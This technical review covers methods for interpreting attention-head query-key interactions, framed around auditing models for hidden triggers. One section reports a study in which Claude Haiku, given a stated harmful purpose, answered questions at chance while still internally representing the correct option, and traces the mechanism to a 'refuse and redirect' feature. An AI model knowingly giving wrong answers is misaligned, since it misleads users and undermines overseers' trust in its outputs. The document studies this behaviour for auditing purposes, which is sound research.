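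To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where these heads compute their attention scores. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is fairly strong evidence, because the change left the rest of the model's information about "Sally" in place. They needed to change so many heads partly because later heads seem to compensate. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

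The account leaves out position. If a text names two aunts, the model presumably has to prefer one, and Kamath and colleagues did not study how it does so. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) reports that the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B differ in how they choose among several earlier matches, and that the choice depends on context. One explanation may therefore not cover all of a model's induction heads.

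When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". The listed terms follow the same pattern as the worked table. "Mary" features interact with key features for the token after "Mary", and features for aunts and uncles interact with each other, while the cross terms are weak. A single comparison could not produce this pattern, because it would multiply one number for each query feature by one number for each key feature, and the product of the two cross terms would then equal the product of the two strong terms. In the worked table, which uses invented numbers, the strong terms multiply to 4.8 and the cross terms to 0, so the table has rank 2. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the real table has rank at least 2. They also found other contributions, including one from the query-side bias that raises the score for names whatever the query.

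### Opposites

Haiku outputs "grand" (large) when prompted in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). Kamath and colleagues suspected that certain heads turn a concept into its opposite, and the loadings pointed to a limited set of heads. Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

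*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studies the same kind of prompt in a model trained to attend sparsely, and reports agreement with these results. In that model, five query-key pairs in late layers account for 80% of the effect that features for "large" have on the answer "small". The agreement is loose, because the "opposite" features act on the key side there, whereas the intervention in Haiku changed them on the query side.

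### Multiple choice and withheld answers

When Haiku is asked which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, its answer depends on heads that attend to the correct option. In the main interaction that Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe in *HeadVis*, a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question interacts with a "correct answer" feature on the key side. The query-side bias also interacts with "correct answer" features, so the heads favour correct answers even without a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by lowering the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and raising them on those of another option, and report that the results supported it.

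Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used the same heads to study behaviour much closer to what an auditor looks for. Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions, but when the user first stated a harmful purpose, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level. The "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option in 93% of these cases, so the model usually still represented which answer was right.

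The change was in the attention scores. The positive terms from the normal case were still present, but negative terms now opposed them. These came from a query feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" interacting with key features for harmful content, and they often pushed the correct option's score below the wrong one's. Lowering this one feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when the researchers changed it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads.

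They also compared the coupling with those of 1,000 random feature pairs at a typical head of this kind, and it was 3.4 standard deviations below their mean. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, and the intervention is stronger evidence. A token pair can easily have 10,000 active feature pairs, and if couplings followed a normal distribution, about three of those would be at least this negative.

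The explanation is still incomplete. Lowering the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, although raising it on the wrong option brought accuracy to 81%. Error terms also interacted with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways the researchers could not characterise. They also do not know where the mechanism came from. The base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful context.

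An online essay, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that such features cannot be the general mechanism. A model reads from left to right, so if the question comes after the options, no feature on an option's tokens can mark it as correct. The author tested three Llama models, each on a type of question that it answered with over 90% accuracy whether the question came before or after the options. The heads with the largest direct effects on the answer were nearly the same in both orders.

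This rules out "correct answer" features when the options come first, but it is weaker evidence about the usual order. The author concedes that the same heads could use different features for each order. Comparing the query-key terms for both orders would show whether they do. The experiment also did not include Haiku, the model in which interventions give direct evidence that the feature matters.

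### Heads that check statements

Haiku confirms that a banana is yellow and denies that it is red. Two groups of attention heads compare the stated colour with the banana directly. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. In "concordance" heads, a match such as "yellow" with "banana" raises the attention score and a mismatch lowers it. In "discordance" heads, the effects are reversed. The group that attends to "banana" then writes a feature for a plausible statement (concordance) or an implausible one (discordance), which leads to "Yes" or "No" respectively.

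On the yellow prompt, the researchers raised a "red" feature and lowered a "yellow" one, only in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took a larger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads, possibly because a statement must pass several checks to count as correct and is rejected if it fails any of them.

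The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The query side has features for numbers that are 5 apart, and these raise the concordance heads' score for "5" and lower it for "6". Again, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first calculates the sum. A check like this could accept a false statement that happens to have the expected property.

The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ provide supporting evidence that does not depend on the dictionary. They are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. A positive eigenvalue means the score rises when both tokens have the same component along the corresponding eigenvector, as expected for a head that detects agreement.

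### What the lists leave unexplained

Reconstruction error appears at two points. Within a score, an error term has a size but no description, as in the study of withheld answers. Earlier in the computation, error can obscure where a feature came from, as it did for the "correct answer" features. The feature on "1945" seems to combine information about that year with information from the question's words about the end of the war, but the trace goes no further. Kamath and colleagues can therefore explain how the model finds the option marked as correct, but not how it decides which option to mark. Lee and colleagues instead break attention scores into subspaces found by comparing matching and non-matching tokens, and calculate how much of each score remains unexplained. The same figure would be useful beside any list of query-key terms.

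A separate difficulty is that tokens compete for attention. A negative term that lowers one token's score can increase the attention to another token whose own terms have not changed. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every candidate token, including the negative ones, but they have to search by hand for the negative terms that matter.

Franco and colleagues address this by measuring effects on the attention weight. Their method, ACC++, splits each token's vector by the earlier component that wrote each part and by the directions the head is sensitive to. It estimates how much each piece contributes to the weight after the softmax, so a piece that raises all the scores equally counts as contributing nothing. It then removes the top pieces one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The pieces do not come with the meanings that a dictionary aims to provide, so Franco and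 colleagues had a language model describe them. They then tested whether each description fitted the texts where the piece was strongest better than it fitted random texts. The share that passed was 63% in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

### Why one prompt can mislead

Only active features contribute terms, so the list for one prompt can't show what a head would do with features that the prompt doesn't activate, such as those of a hidden trigger. HeadVis, a tool by Luger and colleagues, helps by showing a head's attention on examples from a broad collection of text. It can also list the query-key terms for any pair of tokens in those examples. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the interpretability site Neuronpedia offered HeadVis for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The public code, Anthropic's *headvis*,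 lists query-key terms only if the user supplies a trained dictionary and writes the server functions that compute the terms.

One early-layer head in Haiku was already known to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to an earlier one. On broader text, it also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that one head does three unrelated jobs. The terms for individual years seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, so the terms did not give the exact rule.

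A head involved in multiple choice turned out to have a broader role. Its most active examples included sentiment classification and dialogue, but no multiple-choice questions. In each example, the head matched a query for a kind of content to content of that kind that the model had marked as relevant. Different examples used entirely different features, but the head's key matrix mapped the "correct answer" feature close to other features for relevant content. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general function, but they do not have a description precise enough to test across the whole dataset.

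Narrow prompts can make a head look simpler than it is. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each claim five cities are in the same country, when one is not. In 98% of these sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's attention was much less regular in ordinary text. In one example, the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. The largest query-key term paired an "Ivory Coast" feature with a "Zambian" feature, which an earlier head had copied onto "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Neither the word "a" nor the test sentences about cities would have suggested this explanation.

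Circuits can also differ between prompts for the same task. Franco and colleagues traced how models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, the signals the heads used depended strongly on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they depended more on small changes in wording. An auditor who lists the terms for one prompt therefore needs to repeat the analysis on reworded prompts before treating the result as the model's general method.

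## Reducing millions of feature pairs to a readable list

An auditor looking for an unknown trigger would like to read the couplings of all feature pairs, including pairs that no test prompt has activated. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, one head has $16{,}384^2 = 268{,}435{,}456$ couplings. Reading them at one per second would take eight and a half years, and even GPT-2 Small has 144 heads.

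### Why low rank does not make the table readable

Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The couplings of one head then form the table

$$C = D^\top W_{QK}\, D = (W_Q D)^\top (W_K D).$$

Each column of $W_Q D$ is the query that one feature produces by itself, and each column of $W_K D$ is one feature's key. If the head has 128 dimensions, each matrix has 128 × 16,384 = 2,097,152 entries. Together, their 4,194,304 entries determine the whole table, which is 64 times as large and has rank at most 128.

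A low-rank table can have many non-zero entries, because low rank only means that the entries repeat one another. Suppose a head responds to a single direction, and 200 features have some component along it. The table has rank 1 but 40,000 non-zero couplings. If "legal text" points one way along this direction and "computer code" points the other way, each attracts itself and repels the other, so four cells record one fact about the head. A table in which each of 16,384 features attracts only itself would be easy to read, with one non-zero entry per feature, but its rank would be 16,384. A head with 128 dimensions can only approximate such a table, leaving stray values in the other cells.

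Keeping only the largest couplings can still leave some that don't matter. If queries and keys pointed in random directions in 128 dimensions, the cosine between a query and a key would typically be about 0.09, but about 350 of 268 million pairs would exceed 0.4 by chance. Even a strong coupling has no effect if its two features never occur in the same text.

Rewriting the matrix in fewer pieces doesn't by itself produce a short list either. The standard singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each reading along one direction and writing along another. But each piece still connects to almost every input and output dimension, as Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. A short list therefore needs some further assumption about which pairs, directions or inputs matter.

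### Learning which pairs a head needs

A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 Small used training to select which couplings to keep. It began by training two small dictionaries for a layer, one for queries and one for keys, with 2,400 features each. The dictionaries were trained to reproduce the attention weights rather than the full query and key vectors, because much of the variation in attention scores barely changes the weights. If one token scores 5, for example, another token's weight is near zero whether it scores −8 or −12.

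In the second step, every coupling got a multiplier that started at 1. Training pushed as many multipliers as possible to zero while keeping the attention weights close to the original ones. The table for a layer's 12 heads started with 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 = 69,120,000 entries. Between 25,000 and 51,000 of them, less than 0.1%, remained in each of the three layers tested.

The multipliers account for only part of this reduction. Between 80% and 95% of the features in each dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active after training. If 80% are dead on both sides, only 4% of the pairs (about 2.8 million) can ever contribute, and if 95% are dead, only about 173,000 can. Having so few live features might mean that attention uses few properties, but it could also result from poor training.

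The surviving pairs varied in how easy they were to understand. One matched a query feature for months with a key feature for numbers that could be days of the month. Many others were hard to interpret, partly because the live features were active on unusually many tokens. One such query feature was strongly coupled to a key feature that was active only on the token that starts every text. Heads often attend to that token when there is nothing useful to copy, so this pair may work as an off switch.

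Learned masks are hard to use in an audit for two reasons. Training has to start from the full table, which would have 3.2 billion entries for 12 heads and dictionaries of 16,384 features. The penalty on non-zero multipliers would also probably remove a pair that matters only when a rare trigger appears, because removing it would barely raise the training loss.

### Comparing tokens that match with tokens that don't

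Lee and colleagues avoid the table by starting from a property that the researcher already has in mind. For each query vector $q$, they collect a key $k^+$ from a token that matches the query in this property and a key $k^-$ from one that does not, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They then average the products over many examples and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big].$$

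This small matrix, called the contrastive covariance, has one row and one column for each dimension of the head. Unlike a true covariance, it is computed without subtracting the means.

To see why the subtraction isolates the property, suppose that two independent hidden variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, determine the vectors, both with mean zero. Write the query as $q = Q_1 z_1 + Q_2 z_2$ and a key as $k = K_1 z_1' + K_2 z_2'$. Multiplying out $\mathbb{E}[qk^\top]$ gives four terms. The two that mix $z_1$ with $z_2$ average to zero. The term for $z_2$ is the same for matching and non-matching keys, so it cancels. What remains is

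$$\Delta C = Q_1\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[z_1 (z_1^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[z_1 (z_1^-)^\top\big]\Big) K_1^\top.$$

If $z_1$ consists of three independent signs, each +1 or −1, the first average is the identity matrix. A non-matching key has one of the seven other combinations, and if all seven are equally likely, their average is −1/7 times the correct one. The bracket is therefore 8/7 times the identity, and $\Delta C$ has rank 3 if the head keeps all three signs separate. An SVD of $\Delta C$ then gives pairs of directions that encode the variable on the query and key sides, with a singular value for the strength of each pair. Lee and colleagues estimate the rank by counting how many of the largest singular values are needed for their squares to reach 99% of the total.

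Lee and colleagues tested this on their artificial task, in which a single head had to find the one token out of 16 whose two hidden variables matched the query. The method recovered the correct ranks as long as the variables together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. They then swapped the coordinates of both variables between the correct token's key and another token's key, and all the attention moved to the other token. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect. This control becomes uninformative when the variables fill nearly the whole head, because any swap of that size replaces almost the entire key.

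When the variables needed more dimensions and the head compressed them, the estimated ranks no longer matched the true ones. Nobody knows how often this compression happens in real models, where a head may respond to far more than two properties.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out the list items belonging to a requested category. The contrastive covariance for each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had rank 1, so five directions described how a head with 128 dimensions handled them. Swapping two tokens' coordinates along these directions moved attention from one category to another far better than swapping them along five random directions. Some attention did not move, which suggests that the heads also use other features.

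In a second experiment, the model read a prompt that named nine objects and their boxes, then had to say which box one of the objects was in. A model can find the box from the object's position in the list or from the word itself. In a typical head, the position took up two or three dimensions and the word took up nine or ten. Changing either part moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it. Lee and colleagues repeated the interventions for both experiments in Qwen3-4B.

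Because the score is linear in the query, it can also be split exactly into a part for place, a part for the word and an unexplained remainder. If the place and word subspaces overlap, the shared contribution goes to whichever part is removed first. In the example prompt, the word contributed more than the place, though perhaps only because its subspace is larger.

An auditor can use this method to find out how a head handles a suspected property, without training a dictionary. But the auditor has to specify the property and build matching examples, so the method can't reveal a trigger that nobody has thought of.

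### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, need neither a dictionary nor a suspected property. They apply the SVD directly to a head's query-key matrix, so that

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{m=1}^{r} \sigma_m u_m v_m^\top, \qquad s = \sum_{m=1}^{r} \sigma_m\,(u_m^\top x_q)(v_m^\top x_k).$$

The query-side directions $u_m$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the key-side directions $v_m$. Each $u_m$ interacts only with its own $v_m$, and the singular value $\sigma_m$ is the strength of that interaction. In GPT-2 Small, the head dimension $r$ is 64, so every score is the sum of 64 terms.

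Franco and Crovella shorten the list further by discarding as noise the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less. For example, if the terms are 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the score is 13. The rule discards 2, 1, −1 and −3, which add up to −1, and keeps 9 and 5. They tested the rule on 256 sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, using cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token. It usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often two or three. Results on 256 passages of general text suggested that the short lists weren't specific to this task.

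The length of the list depended on what the head does. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one term, while a head that detects repeated words used many, as expected if it must compare two tokens in every respect. Singular vectors work poorly for the second kind of head. If a head weighted all 64 dimensions equally, its singular values would all be equal and any set of perpendicular directions could serve as its singular vectors, so the list would depend on an arbitrary choice.

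The rule can also hide cancellation. If the terms are 6, 5, −4 and −3, the score is 4 and the rule keeps only the 6, although the other three are each at least half as large in magnitude. Franco and Crovella worry instead that the rule may keep too many terms.

Singular vectors are not mathematically guaranteed to correspond to features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella studied when they do in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026). They trained a small model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, along with a head that had to attend when the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another. After training, the head's matrix had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features.

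A theorem explains this result. If the desired score depends on one query feature $x$ and one key feature $y$, the trained matrix has rank 1 and singular vectors

$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y,$$

where $\Sigma_X = XX^\top$, the columns of $X$ are the directions of all the query token's features, and $\Sigma_Y$ is defined in the same way for the key token. When the features spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity and the alignment is exact. Otherwise, the singular vectors tilt away from crowded directions. In toy heads trained on features about as uneven as the researchers had measured in GPT-2, the average cosine between feature and singular vector stayed above 0.75.

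Real models have no known features to compare with, so the researchers tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few singular vectors should account for the token's relative attention, which is its score minus the average score of the other tokens. In Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors were typically enough for the heads involved in the Mary and John task. When the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random and left the singular values unchanged, a few vectors were no longer enough. The short lists were therefore not a side effect of a few large singular values, and the largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

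This is good evidence that singular vectors are a better choice than arbitrary directions, but it doesn't show that each one is a meaningful feature. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 singular vectors on each side, so if it uses more features than that, some must share a vector. In the toy model, the features that shared had the least influence on attention, and a rarely used trigger could be one of these.

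Singular vectors also supply the directions in ACC++, Franco and colleagues' method for tracing attention weights to earlier components. For the query token of a head in GPT-2 Small's tenth layer, ACC++ splits the token's embedding and the outputs of 108 earlier heads and nine MLPs along 64 directions each, which gives about 7,500 pieces to choose from. An older version chose components and directions separately and used the scores before the softmax. On the Mary and John task in Gemma-2 2B, traces from the older version averaged 7,086 connections, while those from ACC++ averaged 215. Most of the remaining signals use a single singular vector.

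The shorter traces still pass ACC++'s removal test. The researchers choose the threshold for that test by a rule of thumb, and a different value would give a different list. ACC++ also does not trace signals back through MLPs, so it can show that an MLP supplied a signal but not what caused the MLP to do so.

### Turning pairs into rules

A rule such as "if a Canadian city appears earlier and the current word is *speaks*, promote *English*" would be easier to read than a list of directions. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to extract such rules automatically. They train a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Small and look for pairs of input features that switch each output feature on or off.

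The search first picks the 100 key features that would most strongly promote the output feature if the head copied them. For each of these, it picks the 100 query features with the highest couplings, which leaves 10,000 pairs. It then ranks the pairs either by multiplying the coupling by the strength of the copying effect, or by using a small set of texts to estimate how much the output feature would respond to a change in the coupling.

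This shortcut assumes that the features that attract a head's attention are also the ones it copies, but they can differ. For instance, a head might attend to the previous word because of its position and copy whether that word is an adjective. The search could then miss the feature pair that controls the attention.

Friedman and colleagues found rules that promote an output, which they call skip-gram rules, and rules that depend on something being absent. For example, one output feature responds to the end of web addresses through a rule that links "://" with "com". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. More than a quarter of the first-layer features had such absence rules. A few output features seemed to count, such as one that became more active when "games" occurred several times. Absence rules are especially relevant to audits because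 a list of the texts that activate a feature most strongly doesn't show what would have switched it off.

Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most output features well. Later layers needed more rules and had lower accuracy. With the same number of rules, the ranking based on texts found more of the cases where a feature was active, but it also produced more false alarms.

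The test was easier than real use because, for each output feature, it used the 100 texts where the feature was most active and 100 where it was inactive. Suppose a set of rules catches 90% of the active cases and wrongly fires on 10% of the inactive ones. On this balanced test, 90% of its predictions that the feature is active are correct. In ordinary text where the feature is active only 1% of the time, about 8% of those predictions would be correct. The researchers also assigned perfect precision to rules that never predicted an active feature. Their skip-gram rules fire whenever one suitable pair is present, so they ignore other pairs that may move the score in the opposite direction.

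### Reading roles from the weights

Liu and Deng compute every coupling in a head but summarise the results by feature instead of by pair. They treat each feature like a whole token and apply the softmax to its scores with all the other features. A feature is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, its top ten keys receive more than 95% of this simulated attention. It is a "key hub" if the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. Both kinds appear at every depth of the three models tested, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

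The simulation exaggerates how sharply features compete. Because Liu and Deng normalise each feature's direction separately, every feature gets the full length of a token's vector. On a real input, a feature might account for a tenth of that length. If so on both the query and key sides, the actual term is one hundredth of the simulated score, and the softmax output would be far less concentrated.

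Even so, the labels predict effects on real prompts. Liu and Deng removed labeled features on the prompts that activated them most, and compared each effect with that of removing an ordinary feature active on the same token. Removing a query specialist changed its target attention more in 93–100% of comparisons, with a median ratio between 43 and 2,161 depending on the model and layer. Removing a key hub had the larger effect in 88–98% of comparisons, with median ratios from 9 to 37. These are strong results for predicting which features affect attention, but they don't identify the partner in each interaction.

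The features with the largest roles in attention may also be the hardest to describe. In most layers of both Gemma models, features clearly linked to particular words took less part in attention than other features did. Llama's early layers showed the reverse, perhaps because recognising the incoming words takes a lot of attention there.

### How much each method leaves out

The lists differ in what they count, so their lengths aren't comparable.

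| Method | Needed beforehand | What the auditor reads | Check on the part left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned mask | Two new dictionaries and the full table | 25,000–51,000 pairs per layer | Change in attention weights |
| Contrastive covariance, Lee and colleagues | A suspected property and matched examples | 1–10 directions per property | Unexplained score for each token |
| Singular vectors, Franco and Crovella | One run on a prompt | Usually 20 or fewer of 64 terms | None, as the kept terms always reach the full score |
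| Attention rules, Friedman and colleagues | Dictionaries for the head's input and output | About 100 rules per output feature | Errors in predicting whether the feature is active |
| Weight-only roles, Liu and Deng | One dictionary | Features labelled by role | None for individual scores |

Only contrastive covariance leaves a remainder in the same units as the score. The full set of singular vectors leaves no remainder, but most of its 64 terms have no description. Friedman and colleagues leave the dictionary's reconstruction error out of their rules, so a rule can look complete even when the error accounts for much of the attention.

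The weight-only approach helps with unknown triggers because it covers features that no available prompt activates. It still fails if the dictionary has no feature for the trigger. Singular vectors don't have this problem, but without a prompt that contains the trigger, an auditor can't see which singular-vector terms the trigger uses.

### Why the dictionary changes the count

Doubling a dictionary from 16,384 to 32,768 features quadruples the number of couplings per head to about 1.07 billion. The head hasn't changed, and the rank of the coupling table is still at most 128. Larger dictionaries often split a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, if "name" becomes five features on the query side and five on the key side, one coupling becomes 25.

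The number of terms on a single input can also change, even if the dictionary stays the same size. Suppose a head responds only to direction $e_1$, so that $W_{QK} = e_1 e_1^\top$, and the two tokens are $x_q = 2e_1$ and $x_k = 3e_1$. With $e_1$ and $e_2$ as the features, there is one query-key term, and it equals 6. Another dictionary might use the diagonal directions $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$. Both features are then active on both tokens, every coupling is 1/2, and the score is the sum of four terms of 1.5 each. Both dictionaries reconstruct the tokens perfectly, so we can't choose between the two counts using reconstruction error alone.

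Some dictionaries contain interactions of their own. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder whose decoder also adds directions for products of features. In one example, "coffee" and "star" combine to represent Starbucks. An ordinary dictionary could instead represent Starbucks with a single feature and no interaction. The choice of dictionary also affects the order of the interactions in an attention score. If both tokens contain products of two features, multiplying out the score gives products of four activations, so the rule that a score has no interactions above pairs no longer holds.

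A researcher can also divide the weights instead of the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method called VPD, which writes the query and key matrices as sums of rank-one subcomponents. If $W_Q^h = \sum_a p_a^h\, g_a^\top$ and $W_K^h = \sum_b t_b^h\, w_b^\top$ for head $h$, the score becomes

$$s^h = \sum_{a,b} (g_a^\top x_q)\,\big(p_a^h \cdot t_b^h\big)\,(w_b^\top x_k).$$

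The units are now pairs of subcomponents. The middle factor, like a coupling, depends only on the weights, and the whole product corresponds to a query-key term. All heads in a layer share the reading directions $g_a$ and $w_b$, so we can see one mechanism at work across several heads.

This approach also depends on how well the pieces replace the original. Yan and colleagues found that the original form of VPD was not accurate enough for their comparison when it replaced a single MLP matrix. Their method writes each weight matrix as the product of two matrices with few non-zero entries, so each unit reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. After fine-tuning, these products could replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once. But the coordinates of the residual stream have no clear meaning by themselves, so having fewer connections doesn't make a unit's role obvious.

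To claim that one model has fewer interactions than another, researchers therefore need the same kind of dictionary for both, similar numbers of active features, similar reconstruction error, and the same rule for ignoring small terms. If the result reverses when they retrain the dictionaries at a different size, the difference may come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

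## Where interactions of three or more features arise

Every method for listing or shortening query-key terms relies on the attention score having no interactions among three or more features. These interactions arise elsewhere in the transformer from normalising the vectors that a head reads, passing the scores through a softmax, multiplying the attention weights by values, and stacking layers. An auditor can avoid some of these interactions by explaining a different quantity.

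### Normalisation

Normalisation divides a token's vector by a measure of its size, so each feature on the token changes how much the others contribute. Suppose a key token has three features in perpendicular directions, with activations 3, 4 and 12, and the head responds only to the first. For simplicity, assume the normalisation divides by the vector's length.

| Features present | Length | Score |
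| --- | --- | --- |
| first | 3 | 1 |
| first and second | 5 | 0.6 |
| first and third | 12.37 | 0.243 |
| all three | 13 | 0.231 |

Without the first feature, the score is zero. The three-way interaction is therefore 0.231 − 0.6 − 0.243 + 1 = 0.388, even though the second and third features are not coupled with the query.

The fixed divisor that keeps lists of query-key terms exact also removes this interaction. The first feature then contributes 3/13 = 0.231, whichever other features are present. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) takes this approach, dividing the output of each earlier head and MLP by the standard deviation of the complete vector.

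*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni and Schaeffer, 2025) removed the normalisation layers from every size of GPT-2. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, this raised the cross-entropy by only 0.03. Researchers could then calculate each component's direct effect on the output exactly. However, attribution patching, a fast linear estimate of what would happen if one activation changed, did not become significantly more accurate, so most of its error probably comes from other nonlinear steps. An auditor who used this approach would also have to show that the altered model still had the behaviour of interest.

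### Competition in the softmax

Suppose two features on a key token both match the same query feature, and each adds 3 to the token's score. The score is 0 with neither key feature, 3 with one and 6 with both, so the two contributions simply add. If every other token has a score of 0, the softmax gives these attention weights:

| Other tokens | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Interaction |
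| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.691 | 0.978 | −0.303 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.288 | +0.249 |

Both rows have the same features, activations and couplings. One feature already draws most of the attention when there are nine other tokens, so the second adds little. When there are 999, one feature has almost no effect, but two together draw more than a quarter of the attention.

If a token starts with a score of 0 and two features add positive amounts $u$ and $v$ to it, their interaction is negative when the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over the other tokens is less than $e^{(u+v)/2}$, and positive when it is greater. In the example, the threshold is $e^3$, or about 20 other tokens with a score of 0. An auditor who reads negative interactions as redundancy and positive ones as synergy would describe the same two features as redundant in a short prompt and synergistic in a long one.

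If the auditor also removes the query feature, both contributions disappear and the weight returns to 0.100 or 0.001, regardless of which key features are present. The two key features then don't interact, so the entire −0.303 or +0.249 comes from the interaction of all three features.

Features on different tokens can interact too, because a feature that raises one token's score takes attention away from the others.

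To extract absence rules from GPT-2 Small, Friedman and colleagues took the key feature that most strongly promotes an output feature and the query feature most strongly coupled to that key feature. They then looked for a distractor, meaning another key feature that attracts the same query more strongly but works against the output. Among texts that contained the original pair, 5–25% also contained the distractor, and the output feature was less active on average in those texts. In a further test on the first layer, they added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, and the output feature weakened as the number of copies grew. This test is better evidence than the count of absence rules, because the paper reports that count inconsistently, as over a quarter in one place and as over a third or a majority elsewhere.

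Some rules need interactions of every order. Friedman and colleagues describe a way for a head to count a repeated word by letting the token that starts the text absorb the remaining attention. Suppose this token and each copy of the word have equal scores, and all other tokens have negligible weight. One copy then gets 1/2 of the attention, two copies together get 2/3, and three get 3/4. If removing a copy means hiding it from the head, the interaction of $n$ copies is

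$$\frac{(-1)^{n+1}}{n+1},$$

which is −1/3 for two copies, +1/4 for three and −1/5 for four. Ten copies produce 1,023 non-zero interactions, although a person could state the rule in one sentence: more copies attract more attention, with diminishing returns. A long list of interactions can therefore come from a simple mechanism.

The exponential is one source of these higher-order interactions, because $e^s = 1 + s + s^2/2 + \dots$ and squaring a score multiplies its query-key terms together. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) shows that linear attention, which omits the exponential and takes less compute, corresponds to the first-order term of such an expansion. In linear attention, each token's weight also hardly depends on the other tokens, which simplifies an audit. But *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) argues that this lack of competition spreads attention too widely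 and makes it hard to pick the best match from many good ones.

### Explaining a comparison between tokens

The softmax divides every token's $e^{s}$ by the same total, so this total cancels when we compare two tokens:

$$\ln\frac{a_k}{a_j} = s_k - s_j.$$

In the example, the log ratio between the matching token and any other token is 0 with neither key feature, 3 with one and 6 with both. The interaction between the key features is zero, with nine other tokens or 999. "Why did the head prefer this token to that one?" is again a question about pairs of features. If feature $m$ has activation $y_m^{(k)}$ on one token and $y_m^{(j)}$ on the other, its term with query feature $i$ is

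$$z_i\,\big(y_m^{(k)} - y_m^{(j)}\big)\,c_{im}.$$

A feature that is equally active on both tokens cancels out. With rotary position embeddings, the coupling differs between the two tokens, so the auditor has to calculate each token's term separately before subtracting.

This comparison suits the case in which Haiku withheld correct answers, because the auditor knows which two options to compare. It is less convenient when a token has to be compared with hundreds of others. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) instead uses relative attention, which is the token's score minus the average score of the others. This equals the average of the token's log ratios with all the other tokens, so it too has no interactions above pairs. Franco and colleagues split this quantity into a few singular-vector terms.

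Franco and Crovella present the same method in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* and give one guarantee: if a token gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a token has a score of 3, one rival has 8 and eight others have 0. The token's relative attention is 3 − 8/9 = 2.11, because the rival's score is averaged over nine tokens. But the token's attention weight is only 0.007, because the rival takes 99% of the attention.

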